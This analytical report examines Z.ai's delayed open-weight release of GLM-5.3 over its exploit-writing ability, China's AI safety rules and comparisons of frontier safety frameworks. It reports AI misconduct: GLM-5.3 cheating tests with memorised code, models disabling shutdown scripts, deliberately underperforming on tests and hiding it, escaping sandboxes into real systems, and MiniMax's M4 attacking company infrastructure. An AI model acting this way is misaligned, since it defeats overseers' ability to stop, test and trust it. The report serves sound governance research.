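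The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June (CAISI, 2026). On 14 August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company said the delay was because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

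Z.ai was concerned because, in its tests, GLM-5.3 was modestly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws but far better at turning them into working attacks.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Find known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
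| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build working attacks in 869 tasks | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Complete complex work using typed commands | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

The comparison with other companies' models on ExploitGym needs some care because the result depends partly on speed. As noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, Z.ai adjusted the time limit for how fast each model produces text instead of using ordinary clock time.

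Z.ai wrote on its model card that the cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected", although Axios reports that the company had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Z.ai was surprised by how much the model also improved at exploiting them. This is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities during training, because a developer that tests only at the end may find that it has already built a model it did not want.

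### Who had access during the delay

Z.ai said that selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. The company had already worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Their trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, and SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that about half were of at least medium severity. Organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology can apply to join the *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, according to an online copy of its application form.

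Z.ai withheld the model's weights at the public launch, but subscribers as well as partners could use the model. SiliconANGLE reported on launch day that it was available through Z.ai's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month, and 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reported that all subscribers could use it from that day. Tse and colleagues describe a stricter sequence, in which vetted partners evaluated the model before broader access was allowed. That may be true of an earlier stage of testing, or of access to the model's full cyber abilities.

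The delay was still a meaningful restriction, because Z.ai could monitor its subscribers and cut them off. It acknowledged that it would lose this control after publishing the weights. The delay fits the framework's yellow zone, which allows a developer to offer a model through its own service while it considers whether to publish. Unlike OpenAI's pauses in the same year, the delay did not involve stopping development.

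Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the outset, before it had finished the tests. In a red-zone suspension, the release would instead depend on the outcome of a new evaluation. Z.ai could have postponed the release again if the tests had gone badly, but it did not publish what result would have led it to do so.

### The release of the weights

Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities (IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026)). noze dates the weights to 25 August, so the files may have gone online shortly before the announcement.

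According to 杨, the work was meant to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring what the model does, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two depend on Z.ai's servers, so only the training stays with the published weights. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a small number of harmful examples can undo such training.

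The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, with one unusual condition. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in twelve consecutive months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it is done. He considers the condition practically irrelevant to most users because it targets the largest cloud companies.

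The condition makes some sense as a safety measure because large hosts serve many users and can monitor them. But it leaves out smaller hosts and people who run the model themselves, and criminals are unlikely to respect a licence. It may also serve a commercial purpose by giving Z.ai some control over its largest potential competitors in hosting. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out a day earlier under the ordinary MIT licence, without this condition.

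### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm that Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks before publishing them, but could not see what the company learned in that time. The model card has a long table of capability scores and detailed notes on how Z.ai obtained them, but no results from the safety evaluation. Cornelißen concluded that nobody outside the company could judge what the delay had achieved. He thought it was more significant that a company known for fast releases had delayed one at all.

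A researcher at Concordia AI was more enthusiastic, saying that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. They saw it as a sign that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated. The first point is useful context, but Concordia AI is hardly a neutral judge, since it was about to publish a framework with Z.ai.

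Two weeks can be enough for some independent testing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, the British UK AISI and the American CAISI, tested the model and published their findings while the weights were still unreleased (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released and too late to affect that decision.

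Once the weights were public, several organisations ran their own tests:

- CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of its predecessor (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026)). This supports Z.ai's account of where the largest gains were.
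- The security company Irregular gave the released model 13 simulated attacks that required several steps. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and it refused none (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Z.ai had said it was training the model to reject malicious tasks, but Irregular found a lack of refusals in simulations. This finding is some of the best public evidence of what the two weeks of hardening achieved. It does not prove that the training failed completely, because a model might reasonably accept some tasks that look like authorised security work. But it gives little reason to think the safeguards would stop an attacker.

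Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code reproduced from memory to reach the right answer, even after being told not to, which is relevant to misalignment. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had tried to prevent this kind of cheating during training. Breaking a rule to pass a test is much less serious than resisting shutdown, but Z.ai cannot correct the fault in copies that people have already downloaded, and Irregular warned that rewarding such answers in further training could make it worse.

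### What critics said

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In their simulated tests, simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but did not work against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer, but its criticism is consistent with CAISI's findings. CAISI reported in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

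OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August, during the delay, by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

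Others thought the benefits to defenders were underrated. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, expected the model's low cost to help defensive work. Axios reports that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's models after American models declined to help. Cornelißen also doubted that the release made attacks much easier. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory even in its most compressed form, and someone who could afford the hardware could already pay for access to a commercial model. But he accepted that no provider can block a model that people run themselves.

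How much the delay helped defenders depends partly on how far GLM-5.3 trailed closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model released four months before it. Defenders with access to closed models therefore had months to prepare. Anthropic says that trusted defenders used its restricted Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before similar models became widely available. Two more weeks could help defenders fix urgent flaws, such as those Z.ai and its partners had just found, but added little to that head start.

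The release is also hard to reconcile with the framework that Z.ai published afterwards. The framework places full publication in the green zone, where the risk must remain acceptable even if someone maliciously alters the model. Z.ai could argue that GLM-5.3 met this standard because defenders gained as much from it as attackers, or because the best closed models were more capable. But it has not published an analysis supporting either argument, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company judged the risk acceptable after two weeks of testing or just kept to the date it had announced.

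## What Chinese state rules require where company documents are silent

Z.ai says the delay of GLM-5.3 was its own decision. But a Chinese developer must also satisfy the state before offering a chatbot to the public, and a state rule can substitute for a missing company promise if it covers the same risk at the same stage. China's binding rules come closest to this for external review, because regulators check many models before launch. However, regulators check mainly for harmful or forbidden content, and the binding rules cover little of what the other four provisions require.

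### Which rules bind developers

| Rule or plan | Date | Status | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Binding | Security assessment and registration before certain public services launch |
| Cybersecurity Law | 2016, revised October 2025 | Binding, but the new AI passage adds no duties for developers | Network security, with a mention of AI risk monitoring |
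| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Official plan for public authorities | Emergencies to watch for, including AI security incidents |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | 2025 | Recommended standard | Tests and records for the assessment before launch |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Advisory | Grading incidents and responding to them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Version 2.0 in September 2025, 3.0 in September 2026 | Advisory | Types of risk, including loss of control, and countermeasures |
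| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidelines | Detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents |

Some of the advisory documents have practical force. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, but it describes how a company can pass the assessment that the 2023 measures require, so a company that ignored it would be taking a considerable risk.

The Governance Framework constrains companies more loosely. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote version 3.0 with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can assess companies against it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework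 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence.

The revised Cybersecurity Law is binding, but Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the law's new passage on AI works mainly as a policy signal. Chinese regulations do require companies to report incidents, which can help the authorities limit the damage. But a report arrives after something has gone wrong, and none of the five provisions is a duty of that kind.

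### Who tests a model before launch, and for what

The fullest English account of these rules is in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, where Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) also propose a way to extend them. The 2023 measures apply a registration duty to public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that wants to launch one goes through roughly these steps:

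1. It assembles records showing that its training data complies with the rules, that its staff followed the rules for labelling data, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service.
2. It has the model assessed against the 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that begins with "core socialist values".
3. It submits to the regulator's security assessment and registers the model.

The developer does much of the testing itself. It may commission a third party, but the standards do not require it to, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, says the official approach combines company self-assessment, third-party verification, and regulators' reviews and spot checks (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

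China demands more outside review before a release than the United States does, because a Chinese company must get an official's approval. Google, Meta and OpenAI decide for themselves when to bring in outside testers, and California's Senate Bill 53 does not require developers to get a regulator's approval to release.

The official looks for 31 risks, which fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. None of these categories covers whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A model that declined every politically sensitive question might well pass even if it could write working attacks on a bank's network.

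A February 2024 version of the same requirements did raise these dangers. It told developers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues treat that passage as a precedent for adding such tests now. It could equally suggest that the drafters considered these dangers and decided a filing standard was the wrong place for them.

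State-linked bodies test for some dangerous abilities outside the filing process. In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, reported on 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is close to what American frameworks assess for cyber misuse, but a bad result does not by itself stop a company from registering a model.

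More recent official work has mostly addressed everyday harms. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led benchmark meant to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Enforcement grew stricter in 2026, but *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes this to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's data and technology centre, told state television in September that compliance testing was still incomplete. He wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of the strength of models' safeguards.

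It is also unclear how far the assessment applies to open weights. The 2023 measures apply to companies that provide a service, and a developer that only uploads weights for others to run may not count as one. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists open-source exemptions among the main features of Chinese AI regulation. Most leading Chinese developers also run a public service, so their models would usually be assessed anyway. But the assessment would cover the service with its filters in place, not what others could do with the weights.

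### Models that the public never uses

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, give it to its engineers and let it work on the company's own code for a year without any assessment under the measures. If the company later launches the model publicly, the assessment comes after the period of internal use, when sabotage or an escape could already have happened.

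MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure before the model was released. The measures would not have applied because M4 was not yet a public service. If the damage had been serious, other cybersecurity rules might have required a report, but they would not have required MiniMax to check the model before connecting it to anything valuable.

Ethics review may be a partial exception. China's general measures on ethics in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require institutions doing ethically sensitive research, including some AI research, to set up committees of at least seven people. This is probably why DeepSeek's ethics committee has the same minimum. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* mentions newer regulations on ethics review specifically for AI. An ethics committee can review a project long before it has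 public users, and could object to a risky internal use. However, it would probably need to supply its own criteria for deception or sabotage, and it is part of the company.

The authorities can also restrict internal use when they want to. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. By March, regulators had restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. But these restrictions applied to organisations that adopt an agent, and regulators imposed them after it was in wide use. They did not create a standing rule for a developer's own unreleased models, which are likely to be more capable and less well understood.

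### The power to suspend a service

Chinese regulators can stop a service by refusing to register it or, under Article 21 of the 2023 measures, by ordering the provider to suspend it if the provider will not correct a violation or the violation is serious. Article 21 is stronger than any company's promise in one respect, because Chinese companies cannot rewrite it. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its own pause commitment when it judged that circumstances had changed.

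Unlike the Chinese rules, a stopping commitment specifies in advance which ability would make the developer stop. The difference is clearest during training. If an OpenAI model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity during development, the Preparedness Framework would require stronger safeguards immediately. If the same thing happened at a Chinese developer with no framework of its own, the 2023 measures would have no effect until the company applied to launch a service, and even then the standard tests would not cover that ability. The power to suspend would not apply either, because strong hacking ability is not a violation.

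Suspension is even less effective against open-weight models, because a regulator that shut down Z.ai's own service could not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

The Chinese government might still intervene if it learned of a dangerous model. Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse an informal request from a regulator, and such requests leave few traces. The state could well be stricter in practice than its published rules. But outsiders cannot rely on that, and neither can a developer trying to work out beforehand which model it will have to hold back.

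China's emergency planning covers AI but does not appear to fill this gap. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI at a Politburo study session. The National Emergency Response Plan, published two months earlier, lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously. That seems fair, but the listing sets no duty for developers and no capability level at which they must act.

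The September 2025 guidelines on emergency response are more detailed. TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and sets out steps for preparation, early warning, response and recovery. But the levels rate how bad an incident is, unlike capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do before any incident has happened. A company could follow the guidelines closely without having decided how capable a model it was prepared to release. AI Safety in China also notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

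### Loss of control in the Governance Framework

The state's documents are much stronger than the industry pledge on misalignment, at least in describing the danger. In the first Governance Framework, published in 2024, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

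Both of those versions described something that might happen one day. In version 3.0, TC260 describes things that models have already done. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the ordinary safety risks of models, alongside hallucination. A model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives three examples from industry reports:

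- Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised a test, deliberately did worse on it and concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 does not name the models. The third example fits the escape at OpenAI in July. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, so the problem is not limited to American models. TC260 sensibly concludes that these cases cast doubt on whether people can control and interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also points to early signs of AI systems improving themselves, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee.

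A Chinese developer that leaves misalignment out of its own documents therefore cannot say that the authorities regard it as a foreign preoccupation. But the classification describes bad behaviour without specifying what test result would make a model unacceptable. TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and matches countermeasures to the grade. This is a reasonable way to rank applications, but it is less useful to a developer that has just seen its model fake a test result and is deciding whether to continue. The framework is also advisory, so a developer in that position would break no rule by ignoring it.

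The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closer to imposing an operational duty. They tell developers to improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also state that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures most obviously apply to an agent that misreads its user's instructions. An agent that conceals its aims from its developer would be harder to catch, because the developer must first notice that something is wrong. More detail may follow, since a major standards body has published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.

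It is harder to judge how urgent Beijing considers these risks. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Yet version 3.0 calls promoting innovation the first priority. On catastrophic risk, it refers to actively studying guidelines that everyone could agree on, which suggests that TC260 does not think they exist yet. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in AI Safety in China, accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. The escapes of 2026 came after that report and seem to have had some influence on version 3.0.

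### Theft of model weights

Weight theft gets much less space. TC260 mentions it as one possible result of flaws in chips, the platforms that assign computing work or the networks that connect data centres. The same flaws could let an attacker alter a model or hijack its training. The framework also warns that attackers may tamper with weights or plant a backdoor, a particular danger for open-weight models. Unlike RAND's security levels, these passages do not distinguish a lone criminal from a foreign intelligence service.

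China's Cybersecurity Law requires graded security, although the requirement was not designed for model weights. Under the law's multi-level protection scheme, operators must rank their information systems on five levels according to the harm that damage to them would cause, with stricter controls at higher levels. The computers on which a company trains its models would be ranked too. Senate Bill 53 also legally requires large American developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company chooses how much protection to promise in its framework.

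But the rank depends on how important the system is to the public and to national security, not on what the model stored there can do. If a new version of a model could design a biological weapon, the system's level would not automatically rise. Like a weight-security tier, the scheme sets a minimum level of protection, which may be quite high for a large developer, but it lacks the American tiers' requirement for stronger protection as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

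### The proposal to make safety policies compulsory

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that regulators make registration conditional on a frontier safety policy (their term for a frontier safety framework) and tests for catastrophic risks. Companies have mostly not volunteered these. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and they presented it at an academic conference in June 2026.

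Companies would add the policy to the records they must already keep, and the tests to their existing assessment against the 31 risks. At a minimum, the policy would list several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the extra safeguards that would apply at each. For the tests, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe particular safeguards at fixed levels.

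Their main reason is that such policies suit a system China already has. Its Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Thresholds with planned safeguards would serve the first phase. Regular testing would serve the second, much as seismic monitoring gives warning of an earthquake. They liken the policies to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. This is a shrewd way to present the idea, because it makes an American corporate practice look like a missing part of a Chinese public system.

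They also doubt that voluntary promises will last. When they wrote, none of the three Chinese companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments had published a framework, and Anthropic had just dropped its general commitment to pause. The European Union, California and New York have moved towards requiring or encouraging such frameworks, so China would not be acting alone.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, adds the diplomatic argument that American leaders will not take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices "than even xAI". It argues that a binding law at least as strong as Senate Bill 53 would change this. DeepSeek's December policy weakens the comparison with xAI, if the policy still applies. The broader point holds, since a law would be much harder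 to withdraw than a policy on a company's website.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds only work for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure. They also acknowledge that companies auditing themselves may under-report, that government rules may be too rigid, and that such policies do little for the last two phases, once an emergency has begun.

Attaching the policy to registration creates another weakness. A company would need a policy only to offer a service to the public, so the exemption in Article 2 would survive, and a model that only employees use could stay outside the system. The minimum contents would not guarantee any of the five provisions either. A company could meet the minimum with thresholds for biology and hacking and a list of filters, and leave out a commitment to stop, rules for its own staff, security for its weights and an outside audit. Shanghai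 AI Laboratory's evaluations would at least require the company to test for deception and self-replication, but it would still need a rule for responding to a bad result.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate law, which could go further. They point to a model AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which would require companies to assess risks before and during deployment under a risk management system set up in advance. A Chinese foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) relayed reports that China was also preparing safety standards covering development through deployment. Standards that applied during development could cover the models that Article 2 leaves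 out, but the reports gave no timetable.

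## The gaps compared, and three explanations tested

In the table below, a provision is "present" if the document states both a trigger and a response, and "partial" if it states only one of them. "Unsettled" marks points that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have not made clear in their published accounts of their framework.

| Document | Stopping commitment | Internal-deployment rules | Misalignment criteria | Weight-security tiers | External review |
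| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (US) | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (US) | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Google (US) | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial |
| Meta (US) | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
| G42 (UAE) | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Naver, 2024 (South Korea) | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
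| Naver, version 2.0 (South Korea) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not applicable | Absent |
| Industry pledge, 2024 (China) | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (China) | Present | Partial | Present | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI (China) | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
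| DeepSeek, December 2026 (China) | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Partial |

A provision counted as "present" can be narrow. Anthropic's duty to stop applies in only two competitive situations, Naver's first framework withheld models only because of misuse, and Google words its security tiers as recommendations. Some of the non-Western entries also have little practical effect. The two frameworks that Concordia AI co-wrote are only advice to developers, Naver has probably replaced its 2024 framework, and DeepSeek's policy is no longer on its website. Among the non-Western documents, only G42's is a company's own framework that is clearly still current and includes a commitment to stop.

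The five gaps differ greatly in size. All four American documents have weight-security tiers, compared with one of the other eight. Two of the American documents have rules for internal use, and none of the others do. Stopping commitments are fairly common outside the United States, appearing in five of the eight documents. External review is equally rare in both groups, appearing in one of the four American documents and two of the other eight.

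### Western documents as a control

The four American documents in the table come from companies with some of the most developed frameworks, so the table makes the American side look better than it is. Three published comparisons also include smaller American developers, as well as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France.

| Company | Country | Elements in METR's count, out of 9 | SaferAI's score | AI Safety Index grade for frameworks |
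| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | UAE | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | US | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | US parent | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | US | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | US | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| Magic | US | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| xAI | US | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | US | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Naver (2024) | South Korea | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
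| Cohere | Canada | 4 | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | China | No framework | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba | China | No framework | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | No framework | No framework | F |
| Mistral | France | No framework | No framework | F |

In its December 2025 count, METR checked whether each policy contained nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
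- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that draw out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for evaluations
- accountability
- a process for updating the policy

The count gives a weak clause the same weight as a strong one. Naver and Nvidia both score five but share only three elements. Naver's other two are a testing schedule and a condition for withholding a release, while Nvidia's are weight security and a condition for halting development. The count also leaves out misalignment criteria and internal-deployment rules, so G42 could get full marks without either.

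Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider". Their standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which is partly why the median score was only 18%. A company that combined the best clause on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would still score only 54%. The scores measure what the frameworks say, not what companies do, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for a 2025 edition that still contained its general commitment to pause.

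The Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to a panel of seven experts, who graded the domains they knew best. Its framework grades are not a fully independent check on SaferAI's scores, because it used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The panel also graded companies with no framework. It gave them some credit for signing relevant commitments, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having safety teams, so a D- does not describe the quality of a document. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai co-published its framework in November and DeepSeek published its policy in December.

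On these measures, a company's country poorly predicts what its framework contains. The nine American companies average about 21% on SaferAI's scale, and G42 and Naver average 17%. That difference is small compared with the range of the American scores, from 11% to 34%. Cohere, a Western company, is at the bottom of both METR's count and SaferAI's table.

A company's country is a better guide to whether it has published a framework at all. Twenty companies have accepted the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, nine of the eleven American ones had a framework by December 2025, compared with only two of the seven from China, the Gulf and South Korea. Neither of those two was Chinese. Any explanation therefore has to account for why some companies have no framework, as well as why some frameworks lack certain provisions.

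### What each explanation predicts

If different views of risk cause the gaps, developers should leave out clauses only for dangers they doubt. If state rules replace the missing clauses, each gap should match a law that covers the same danger at the same stage. If the gaps exist because the policies are immature, they should shrink as companies revise their frameworks, and the first editions of American frameworks should have had the same gaps.

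| Provision | Different risk views: missing where | State rules: missing where | Immature policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping commitment | The developer doubts the danger that would trigger it | A regulator can block a dangerous model | Added in later editions |
| Internal-deployment rules | The developer worries only about misuse by outsiders | The law covers use inside the company | Added after rules on public release |
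| Misalignment criteria | Developers doubt that models could deceive them or escape control | The law sets a test for such models | Added once usable tests exist |
| Weight-security tiers | The developer sees little harm in others having the weights | The law grades security by a model's abilities | Added as the company's security improves |
| External review | No clear prediction, because reviewers can check for any danger | Officials already test models | Added once suitable reviewers exist |

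### Evidence on risk views

DeepSeek has misalignment criteria, as do both frameworks co-written by Concordia AI, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. This is evidence against the explanation that Chinese developers and experts doubt AI could escape human control, because the clearest sign of that doubt in their documents would be a lack of such criteria.

Statements by Chinese experts and official bodies also count against a general disbelief in extreme risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines version 2.0 of the official AI Safety Governance Framework, which credits Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors. The framework proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations and warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about weapons. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered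 the framework's treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

Some Chinese experts have gone further and called for powers to halt risky AI work. AI Safety in China describes an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He cites warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. In November 2025, a report by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments. The report had a co-leader from the University of Cambridge and international contributors, so it does not represent Chinese opinion alone. Official summaries of the conference's main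 sessions barely mentioned AI.

The difference seems to be more about priorities. In November 2025, CAICT, the think tank that announced the Chinese industry pledge, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CAICT also considered severity and the maturity of the technology, but it ranked chatbot data leaks higher, at medium, because they were likely, although not very severe. It also observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

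CAICT's ranking could help explain why the 2024 pledge asks companies only to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI. But that low priority is based on likelihood, so it can change as models become more capable. By early 2026, CAICT had expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. According to a Concordia AI headline in September, China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI.

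The same reasoning applies to misuse, where Chinese experts have expressed concern without always acting on it. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). Yet the pledge the industry revised there still set no threshold for such dangers.

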